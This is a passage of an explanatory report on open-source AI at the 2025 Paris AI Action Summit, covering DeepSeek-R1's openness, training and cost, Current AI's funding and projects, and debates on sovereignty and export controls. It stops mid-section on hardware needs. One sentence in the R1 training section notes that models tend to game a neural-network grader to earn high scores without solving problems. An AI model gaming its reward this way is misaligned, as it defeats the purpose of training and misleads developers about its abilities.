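# Open-source AI at the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025: Current AI and the effect of DeepSeek-R1

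## The summit, the DeepSeek-R1 release and the meanings of open AI

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France hosted at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it. It was the third such summit, and the first two were about safety. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and South Korea held the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The British organisers capped attendance at 100 people, representing 30 countries with relatively advanced AI capabilities, and the talks dealt with the catastrophic harm that the most capable systems might do. In Seoul, many AI companies signed a commitment on how they would manage the risks of such systems.

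The Paris summit was ten times the size and had a different purpose. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Laura Caroli describes a move from "an exclusive focus on safety" to "action", which in practice meant getting AI into use. More than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries attended. The official themes included investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its own AI sector. Most discussion of safety took place at side events. The summit addressed openness as part of its concern with access. It launched Current AI, a foundation for what the organisers called public-interest AI (data, tools and models built for public benefit and open to participation and scrutiny). It closed with a declaration, the Paris Statement, which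 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

Three weeks before the summit opened, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company with close ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a language model. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Anyone could download it, whereas OpenAI already sold access to a reasoning model, o1, but kept the model on its own computers. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "fully open-source". Elizabeth Gibney, in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, called it an "open weight" model, a weaker and, on the evidence, more accurate description.

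### Degrees of openness

A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively small program that uses them. Developers differ in how much of the model they release and how much they disclose about how they made it.

The most restrictive way to offer a model is only as a service. People who use a closed model such as o1 send text to the maker's computers and get text back, and the maker sets the price and can change or retire the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, train it further and keep the copy for good, although they can learn little from the weights alone about how the model was made. Some developers also publish code. With the complete training code, outsiders can see how the developer filtered the data and what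 settings it used, and can apply the same procedure to their own data. The most open developers also describe the data they used.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, calls only that last arrangement open-source AI. Version 1.0 of its definition, current at the time of the summit, starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To exercise them, people need the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers may hold back data that they cannot legally share, but they must still describe it, say how they obtained and selected it, and list where others can find or buy whatever is obtainable.

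Few well-known models meet this standard. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open source inside organisations, list Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's Mixtral among the systems that do not comply. Their examples of open-source AI include OLMo and Pythia, which are mainly of interest to researchers. The slides are dated 17 January 2025, three days before R1 came out, so the dispute over who may use the word "open" was already under way.

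R1 is hard to place on a single scale of openness because its permissions are about as open as a model's can be, but DeepSeek disclosed little about its training data. DeepSeek released its code and models under the MIT License, a short software licence that lets people use, alter and sell a work with almost no conditions. It also changed its terms so that customers could train other models on R1's outputs. However, it did not publish the training data, and its description of the data for the underlying model amounts to "plain web pages and e-books". Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company zero on each of the first ten indicators, which cover such matters as the main public datasets, the name of the web crawler and the pay of data workers. Someone with every file that DeepSeek released could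 run, sell and retrain R1, but could not rebuild it. R1 is therefore an open-weight model with a very permissive licence, some code and a detailed paper on method.

### How DeepSeek made R1

The starting point was DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each token through a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek trained the base version on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Such a base model continues text fluently and has learned a lot of mathematics and code, but it has not yet been trained to solve problems methodically.

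In Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers explain the next step, an experimental model called R1-Zero. They gave the base model problems whose answers a computer can check: mathematics with a definite result, programming tasks with test cases, and multiple-choice questions in science. They showed it no worked solutions by humans. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and a simple program graded them. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* puts the rule, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. (There was a smaller matter of format too, since the model also earned reward for putting its reasoning between designated markers.) The training method, group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

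$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r is the reward of an attempt, G is the number of attempts, and A, the "advantage", determines how much more or less likely training makes that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Older methods needed a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt was going. Comparing attempts with each other removes the need for that network, which saves memory and computation.

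Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked and corrected its own steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. The method depends on a reliable grader. The researchers avoided using another neural network to grade the reasoning problems because models in large-scale training tend to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem. For tasks like writing, which have no simple check, they regard reliable grading as an unsolved problem.

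R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read, and its reasoning mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek had the resulting model generate many solutions, kept the correct ones, and combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of other tasks for another round of ordinary training. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of these changes lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 75.8% for R1-Zero to 71.5% for R1.

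DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples for distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It trained six existing open-weight models on R1's worked solutions, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. It reported that the two largest performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-mini. Distillation mattered for openness in practice because few people own hardware that can hold R1's 671 billion parameters, while the smallest of the six models fits on an ordinary computer.

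The full model's results were very strong by the standards of January 2025, and it appeared roughly level with o1 on mathematics. Guo and colleagues report 79.8% on the 2024 AIME against 79.2% for o1, and 97.3% against 96.4% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. o1 led on GPQA Diamond, with 75.7% to R1's 71.5%. DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble reaching the model from mainland China. The two companies therefore ran their tests separately, so a gap of less than a point means little.

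Press reports in January 2025 said OpenAI researchers believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, but conceded that the web pages used to train V3 contained text written by those models. Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American he could not be completely sure that R1 had not learned from such examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested it was good enough to work without them. No firmer conclusion seems possible while the training data stays private.

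### What the training cost

The most widely repeated figure about R1 was $5.6 million. *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an AFP story published by Fortune, gave it as the cost of developing the model. The figure is actually for V3, and comes from a paper that had been public since December 2024. It covers much less than the full cost of development.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia GPUs that the company could buy until US export controls stopped sales to China in 2023. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Extending the length of text the model could handle and running the final training stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million. It published R1's training cost only in September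 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer context | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final stages | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
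| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for training V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training cost to a model of V3's size and arrives at about 2.5 million. Sceptics had pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice the computation and performed worse. The research group Epoch AI answered that Llama lacked many of V3's design improvements, so it would be expected to use computation less efficiently. The price per hour, however, is an assumption, and the total cost is proportional to it. At $4 an hour, the same training would cost $11.7 million.

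The total leaves out more than it includes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 table also omits earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. Failed attempts are missing too, although the final V3 run never had to restart from an earlier point. Neither table includes salaries or the cost of acquiring data.

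A rental price already includes a share of the hardware's cost, so adding the full purchase price of the chips would count that share twice. But DeepSeek could do this work only because it had a large cluster. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Those are outside estimates, and High-Flyer used the same chips for trading, so neither they nor the $5.6 million figure can be taken as the cost of R1. They do give an idea of what a newcomer would have to finance before starting.

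DeepSeek is not unusual in spending most of its computation on work other than the final training run. Epoch AI later found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing costs at all three AI companies it examined, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. R1's final run should therefore be compared with the final runs of other models. R1 still cost less on that basis. Scientific American compared its roughly $6 million with the tens of millions that rival models were thought to have cost. That is a severalfold saving, but a much smaller one than suggested by the impression that a small firm had built a rival to o1 from nothing for $6 million.

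### From the release to the summit

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with the weights, the paper, a free chat application and a paid service at $2.19 per million output tokens. By 24 January it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

Investors reacted on Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release and about a month after the V3 paper gave the cost figure. They worried that a cheap Chinese model threatened the American leaders, including Nvidia. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters, in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*, that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% and that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported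 that this was the largest one-day loss of value for any US company.

On 29 January an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report. The report originated at the Bletchley summit, and governments were due to discuss it in Paris. The Paris summit opened on 10 February, exactly two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell.

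## Public-interest AI in the Paris texts and in Current AI

### The argument for openness as a public good

Martin Tisné, France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit, founded Current AI. He also ran the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Tisné wanted openness for reasons that had little to do with any one model. Jeremy Kahn (2025) reported those reasons in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* on the day the summit opened.

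Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public goods in AI is data, not computing power. Much of the data needed to work on cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet. Governments often hold this data but make it hard to access. In other cases, they could create datasets that no company could, provided they protected people's privacy. Developers could then build smaller models for particular tasks. Small models use less energy, and Tisné thought it would be easier to keep them from amplifying bias.

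A published dataset or model is close to what economists call a public good, because copying it costs almost nothing and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Its maker cannot easily charge for it, so companies will tend to produce too little of it, which gives governments or charities a reason to pay. This standard economic argument is much stronger for data than for models. Meta and DeepSeek had already given away expensive models for reasons of their own, but few companies have a commercial reason to record a language with few paying customers. DeepSeek also kept R1's training data private, although it let anyone sell copies of the model.

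R1 also complicates Tisné's claim about the bottleneck. DeepSeek taught the model to reason mainly by training it on problems that a computer could grade, and needed comparatively few new examples from people. But that method requires checkable answers and a base model already trained on the subject, so it helps little with a language or disease that barely appears in the base model's training data. Computing power is also scarce, at least for anyone who wants to build a leading model. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion, four times the total that Current AI's backers had pledged. With so much less money, Current AI had good reason to concentrate on data and small models, whatever the real bottleneck was.

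Tisné also told Kahn that "the market is at a juncture where it could go either way." He thought a few firms with proprietary models might end up with most of the power, or open models might spread it. He also thought that countries other than the United States and China were more "in the same boat" than they realised. If he was right, it made sense for them to share the cost of datasets and tools that each would otherwise pay for alone.

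Ayah Bdeir, who became Current AI's chief executive in 2026, puts more weight on participation. In an interview with Hala Hanna of MIT Solve, which Elisabeth Graham wrote up in *Open Source Is Mischief*, she argued that AI now affects every part of life, so people who will never work in Silicon Valley should help design it. She added that AI grew out of decades of open-source work, so it is wrong for companies to take those gains and close them off. Finally, she argued that police forces, immigration departments and armies use these systems, and that outsiders cannot examine an error in a system they cannot open.

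The argument from open-source origins concerns fairness and does not settle whether a particular model should be open. The argument about mistakes is harder to rebut, but tracing mistakes requires a lot of openness. An investigator with only the weights can reproduce a biased answer but often cannot trace it to the data that caused it.

### What governments signed

The Paris Statement contains a single phrase on open models. The signatories based their actions on science, solutions and policy standards, and described the solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The compliance condition weakens the focus on open models considerably. A government that banned the release of powerful weights could still sign, because the ban would be part of its own framework. The signatories left "open AI models" undefined, so the phrase covers R1 as well as a model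 published with all its data.

The word "open" appears again in the Statement's priorities, one of which is that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In that list, it may mean only widely available. Another priority, avoiding market concentration, is closer to Tisné's argument, but the Statement does not oblige anyone to publish a model or pay for one.

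The most concrete passage concerns a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which the signatories say its founding members have already launched. It is meant to support existing public and private projects and reduce fragmentation among them. The accompanying initiative is meant to sustain "digital public goods" and help with data, model development, transparency, audit, computing power, talent and finance. The Statement does not mention Current AI by name, but the foundation's programme covers many of the same areas.

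The copy of the summit statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 60 signatories: 58 countries (including China and India), the European Union and the African Union Commission. Only ten countries adopted the separate Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest on 11 February, and nine became partners in Current AI.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom gave openness as its reason for not signing the Statement. A British government spokesperson said that the Statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. In his Paris speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government did not connect its national security concerns to powerful open-weight models when it explained its decision, though those concerns could include them.

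### What the organisers had planned before R1

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft dated 7 February, already has the final text's phrase on open models and its passage on the platform, word for word. The openness language was therefore settled before the summit began, although negotiators were still changing other parts. In the draft, for example, participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, while in the final text they only took note of discussions elsewhere. But 7 February was 18 days after R1's release, so the draft cannot show that the openness language predates R1.

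France made public-interest AI one of the summit's themes in 2024 and held a public consultation on the themes that autumn. Others were campaigning for similar goals, including the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In September 2024 it proposed "Public AI", which would give non-profits, public bodies and socially minded companies more access to the technology. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Mozilla was partly motivated by OpenAI's move away from its non-profit roots. Bdeir led Mozilla's AI strategy before she joined Current AI.

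Current AI launched only 22 days after R1's release, and it is hard to believe that seven main funders and nine governments put together a $400 million partnership in that time. Nothing in the plans that Tisné described to Kahn depended on R1. The release probably did make his case that the market might turn towards open models more convincing, because R1, an open model, had just matched o1 on mathematics.

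### Current AI's money and structure

Current AI launched on 11 February 2025, the second day of the summit. Its core partners, according to the MacArthur Foundation's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), were the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic bodies: the AI Collaborative and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. A separate group of "supporters" included Hugging Face and the Japanese company Sakana AI. Kahn took the label to mean that they had committed less money. Eleven technology figures signed an open letter in support, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board.

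The foundation chose three areas of work:

- **Data:** wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education.
- **Openness:** open standards and tools, including what Tisné called a "resilient open source AI ecosystem".
- **Accountability:** transparency, audits of models and datasets, and public involvement.

Current AI planned mostly to make grants. President Macron's statement in the release was broader than Tisné's account, because Macron promised partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power".

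Published accounts of the money and the membership differ, but most of the differences are easy to explain. The number of governments depends on whether France is counted. The launch release mentions eight governments that committed support before the summit, but its full list of country partners has nine: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Kahn also counted France and eight others. The figure of ten is the number of countries that adopted the Paris Charter.

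France contributed €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (2026). That was about a quarter of the total in either currency, because a euro was worth only slightly more than a dollar in February 2025. The launch release does not break down the rest.

Sources describe the $400 million differently. Kahn called it an "endowment", which normally means capital that an institution invests so that it can spend the returns. The launch release called it an "investment", although Bdeir has since said of the backers, "They're not investors, they're funders." The Next Web's word, "commitments", is the safest because it implies that funders have promised the money but leaves open how much Current AI has received.

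Current AI also set a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The MacArthur Foundation describes this as "a total", which suggests that it includes the first $400 million, leaving $2.1 billion to raise. Progress appears slow. In July 2025 Current AI (2025) said it had the backing of "over $400 million", and a year later The Next Web still reported commitments of more than $400 million. A steady pace would have required about $700 million by then.

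The launch release does not explain who would decide on grants, and Current AI took most of a year to find a permanent leader. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and began advertising for its first chief executive in July. Bdeir was in the post by January 2026. She told Hanna that Current AI is "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once", and acknowledged that this makes it complicated to run.

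### What Current AI has produced

Bdeir summarises her strategy as "fund, build, bridge", which means giving grants, assembling products with partners, and connecting the people doing such work. Current AI began with building, and at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 it showed Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI models without an internet connection. *Making AI for everyone*, Current AI and Kalpa Impact's invitation to the event, called it the organisation's "debut collaborative build". The partner was Bhashini, the Indian government's language programme. *Inclusive AI*, Digital Watch's report of the session, describes a prototype that let people ask questions in their own language and get answers offline. The device works in 22 Indian languages, and its makers have published the design for others to build on.

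Suno Sutra is a good example of what Tisné had in mind. It is small, it serves people whom the large companies serve badly, and users' questions never leave the device. Its usefulness is harder to judge, because a summit demonstration shows little about how well the device answers or how many people will own one.

The first grants followed in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. Current AI gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. As The Next Web reports, the projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside its Amazonian territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Measured against the pledges, this is

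$$\frac{\$3.2\text{ million}}{\$400\text{ million}} = 0.8\%$$

That figure covers only grants, not Current AI's spending on its own projects and staff, but it is still low. Humanity AI, another philanthropic fund with similar aims, gave its first recipients $8 million and set aside $10 million more for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Current AI made its first grants a month later.

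When asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir answered, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." This is reasonable for language data, since a modest grant can pay for recordings that nobody else would make, and a dataset keeps its value when models change. The answer is less convincing for Current AI's stated mission of building an alternative AI system "from hardware all the way to the applications", because that goal requires scale.

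The first attempt at such a system was Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each supplying a part such as safety tools or computing power. It is the first product of AI Potluck, a 12-month effort to make an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, from the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), lists some unusual features. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent, lets them delete their data with one click, and displays the tools it is using.

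Alpha Chat uses Apertus, a language model that EPFL built with ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Current AI selected it after an independent evaluation of open-weight models that considered their data provenance, openness, governance and command of languages. The choice supports the idea that public bodies can produce a usable model and let others build on it. It also shows how much Current AI relies on work it did not pay for. The most expensive component came from a Swiss public programme with its own supercomputers, although Tisné did not regard computing power as the bottleneck.

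Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI to build a shared open system for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that developers of large models ignore. The Next Web's main doubt is whether a non-profit can out-build companies that give models away to gain market share. A non-profit probably cannot build the strongest general model, but it has a better chance of building what those companies leave out of their free releases.

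### What open releases leave out

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without a data recipe, the detailed description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Companies were still leaving this out by September 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a data recipe. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and helped to build Alpha Chat, so it had no motive to make open releases look worse than they are.

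The ten-point definition that Mozilla prints beside the count is the Initiative's older one for software licences, which has no requirement about data. That requirement comes from the separate definition for AI. The count also covers only sixteen notable releases. Full disclosure is clearly possible, although the makers of the best-known models do not practise it. In the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss consortium for publishing a model's weights, data and training code, and EPFL describes Apertus in the same terms. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their makers disclose, also rates OLMo, from a research laboratory, as much more open than Meta's Llama.

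Licences have improved more than disclosure has. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence approved by the Initiative. It adds that a licence does not make a model open-source AI, because weights alone do not give people what they need to study and modify it. A hospital can run such a model privately and adapt it, but cannot find out whether the training data included patients like its own. Nor can a community check whether the developer used its recordings without asking.

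The finding is mixed for Tisné's side. Companies now give away very capable weights but keep the data to themselves, which supports the view that the market fails to supply data. But Current AI's grants are far too small to have changed that, and some of its own projects have reasons not to publish everything. Bdeir says that, for some Indigenous languages, missionary translations of the Bible become training data before the communities have agreed to anything. The Amazonian grant aims to keep data under local control, which is different from making it available to all. The Open Source Initiative's definition partly allows for this, because developers may withhold data they cannot legally share if they describe it. The definition does not settle who owns the data, and Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully solved that problem either.

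In the market that "could go either way", open models have so far done better in use than in revenue. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight. OpenRouter is only one service, and its customers are not typical of AI users. In the first edition of its report, Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of real-world use and 4% of revenue. Open models therefore earn little for the people who make them, and somebody has to keep paying for new ones. Bdeir told Hanna that she cannot sell openness on its safety benefits alone. She said governments are currently persuaded by "resilience and sovereignty", because they worry that political decisions in Washington could affect the technology companies they rely on.

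## Open models and national independence after DeepSeek-R1

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to use and control AI without depending on a foreign government or company. France was pursuing it well before R1. Its main hope was Mistral, which had been publishing open weights since September 2023. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI) told RFI that the French government had given Mistral a lot of support and tried to protect it during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. R1 was the best evidence yet that a company other than the American leaders could catch up through openly published work. But DeepSeek was Chinese, and people who wanted stronger national industries could also cite R1.

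### Two lessons from R1

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, told a hearing of French deputies on 5 February 2025 that DeepSeek had shown open source gives newcomers a cheaper and more competitive way to enter the field (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Mistral and the Paris laboratory Kyutai had already taken this route, and she credited Hugging Face, founded by French entrepreneurs, with strengthening it. She wanted Europe to find a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese, with smaller open-source models for specific uses. She expected models to become plentiful and mostly open, so that countries would compete mainly over what they built with them, for example in health or industry.

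Mistral soon gave her argument some support. In June 2025 it released Magistral, its first reasoning model, trained with a version of DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization. Mistral could use that method for free, but it still had to supply the base model and computing power.

Other speakers at the hearing thought computing power mattered most. Christelle D'Intorni, a right-wing deputy, compared France's position with Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project announced in January, and warned that France could become a mere consumer of foreign technology. Benoît Tabaka of Google France said that companies developing models had to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, largely for computing. Google has an interest in saying this because it sells computing power, but DeepSeek's large cluster supports the point. Bouverot also asked for more supercomputing capacity.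 The two positions are compatible because shared work reduces the cost of entry but does not eliminate it.

The disagreement over export controls is harder to reconcile. Four days before the summit, New America's *DeepSeek’s Disruption* (2025) argued that R1 cast doubt on the American policy of keeping advanced chips from China. DeepSeek said it had used about 2,000 chips, compared with 16,000 for Meta's latest model. Pajot's IFRI memo, *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* (2025), considered whether DeepSeek had managed with Nvidia's weaker H800 chips or secretly obtained the better H100s. Both explanations cast doubt on the controls, but the memo added that without them the model might have been more advanced.

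R1 is weak evidence for either side. It shows what a good team could do with H800 chips, which the first export controls allowed, but it is little help in judging the effect of the later, stricter controls.

### The speeches in Paris

Macron closed the first day with a speech, published by the French government as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), in which he mentioned neither DeepSeek nor open source. He presented France's trained people, land and electricity as reasons to invest there, and adapted Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" into "plug, baby, plug". Nuclear plants supply more than 75% of the country's power, France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, and officials had found 35 sites for data centres.

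Macron also urged European companies to "buy European" and pointed to a new agreement between Mistral and the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën. This was a mild form of the national-champions argument, since he also said he wanted to work with American and Chinese companies and hoped American and Asian partners would help manufacture more chips.

In his remarks, as published on the Indian prime minister's website, PM India, Modi called for "open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency" and for countries to pool resources and talent. He also said India was building its own large language model to suit its diversity, and offering start-ups and researchers affordable computing power through a public-private partnership. He evidently saw no conflict between shared systems and a national programme.

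Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made a similar argument in her speech at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit. She named open source as one of three features of European AI, along with cooperation and a focus on industrial uses. She rejected the idea that Europe was too late, arguing that "the AI race is far from over".

Vance offered other countries a partnership led by the United States. In his *Remarks* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He told governments not to tighten their rules on American technology companies. He was also suspicious of large companies that asked for safety regulation, since the rules might protect them from smaller competitors.

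Later in the speech, he warned that authoritarian regimes exported cheap, heavily subsidised technology, such as security cameras and 5G equipment, and that working with such regimes "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named neither China nor DeepSeek in this passage, but the audience could easily apply his next remark, "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product", to DeepSeek's free app, which had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store two weeks earlier.

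That warning applies much more to a free app than to downloaded weights, because DeepSeek cannot see what people do with R1 on their own computers. Vance also did not mention that a government that accepted his offer and rented a closed American model would depend on a foreign company too, even if it trusted that company's government more.

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that he offered to share China's achievements in AI and invited developers from around the world to a conference in Shanghai. The state news agency's account does not mention open source. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, defended open source in Paris. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she said that Chinese researchers and companies considered it beneficial despite its risks,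 and that the complete opacity of some large companies' models was more worrying. Julien Nocetti, a French foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, had told deputies the week before that states could exploit open source for political or strategic ends.

### The investment pledges

Macron's €109 billion was private investment, French and foreign, mostly for computing power, including data centres. Semafor (2025) reported that he presented it as France's answer to Stargate. In his speech, he called the two equivalent relative to market size. That is about right by population, since the United States has roughly five times as many people as France and a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion is $100 billion, while €109 billion was worth about $112 billion. However, the comparison leaves out American investment in projects other than Stargate.

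The EU's plan had a larger headline figure. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes InvestAI as a €200 billion initiative, but three-quarters of that total was private pledges. According to von der Leyen's speech, investors and companies in a separate European AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, which InvestAI would "top up" with €50 billion. The Commission's first contribution was to come from existing EU programmes, so some of the public share was not new money.

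The most specific part of the plan was a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, nearly fifty times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Building on this scale may seem a strange response to a model known for its low cost. Pajot warned that Europe risked copying the American belief that bigger is better, and would have preferred it to pool computing and research. The Commission did plan to let researchers and companies share the gigafactories, which partly meets that preference.

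As with Current AI, the three weeks between R1's release and the summit were too short to arrange these pledges, so R1 probably changed how leaders presented them more than the amounts. The summit's language emphasized openness, but far more money went to infrastructure. France's figure was about 280 times the initial pledges to Current AI. That money does not buy sovereignty directly. A foreign-owned data centre in France is subject to French law, but its owner decides who may use it, and most of its chips will probably be American.

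### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to the company. Pajot writes that the app's data goes to servers in China, where the 2017 Intelligence Law entitles the authorities to access data held by companies. Some transfers were unencrypted, and the security firm Wiz found a leak that exposed users' queries. At the end of January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Pajot also mentions attempts to ban the app in Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. At the hearing in Paris, the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou asked why France had not followed Italy.

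The Italian order concerned how DeepSeek handled people's data, and did not stop anyone in Italy from running R1 on their own machines. The privacy objection to DeepSeek's app is therefore strong, but it is weak when applied to R1's weights.

Political censorship is different, because training can build it into the model. Bouverot told deputies that DeepSeek could give slanted answers to some political questions, and Pajot found that its answers on Tiananmen, Taiwan and the Uyghurs followed Beijing's line. Moving such a model to a French server does not change what it has learned. But people who hold the weights can train it further, which outsiders could not do with a closed model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version of R1 that answered such political questions, and reported almost no loss of reasoning ability. It is still hard to know what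 to correct, since a government may not think to test for every bias and cannot inspect R1's training data.

Holding the weights also gives people some protection against their supplier. Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August 2026. Customers of DeepSeek's own service had to pay more or move, while those with the weights could run the model themselves or hire another company to run it. Tabaka said at the hearing that an open model still locks its users in if only one cloud provider offers it.

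### Chips and the next model

Running a large model takes a lot of hardware. R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of chip memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia chips. Smaller models need less hardware but are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server was ten points below the top score on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below.

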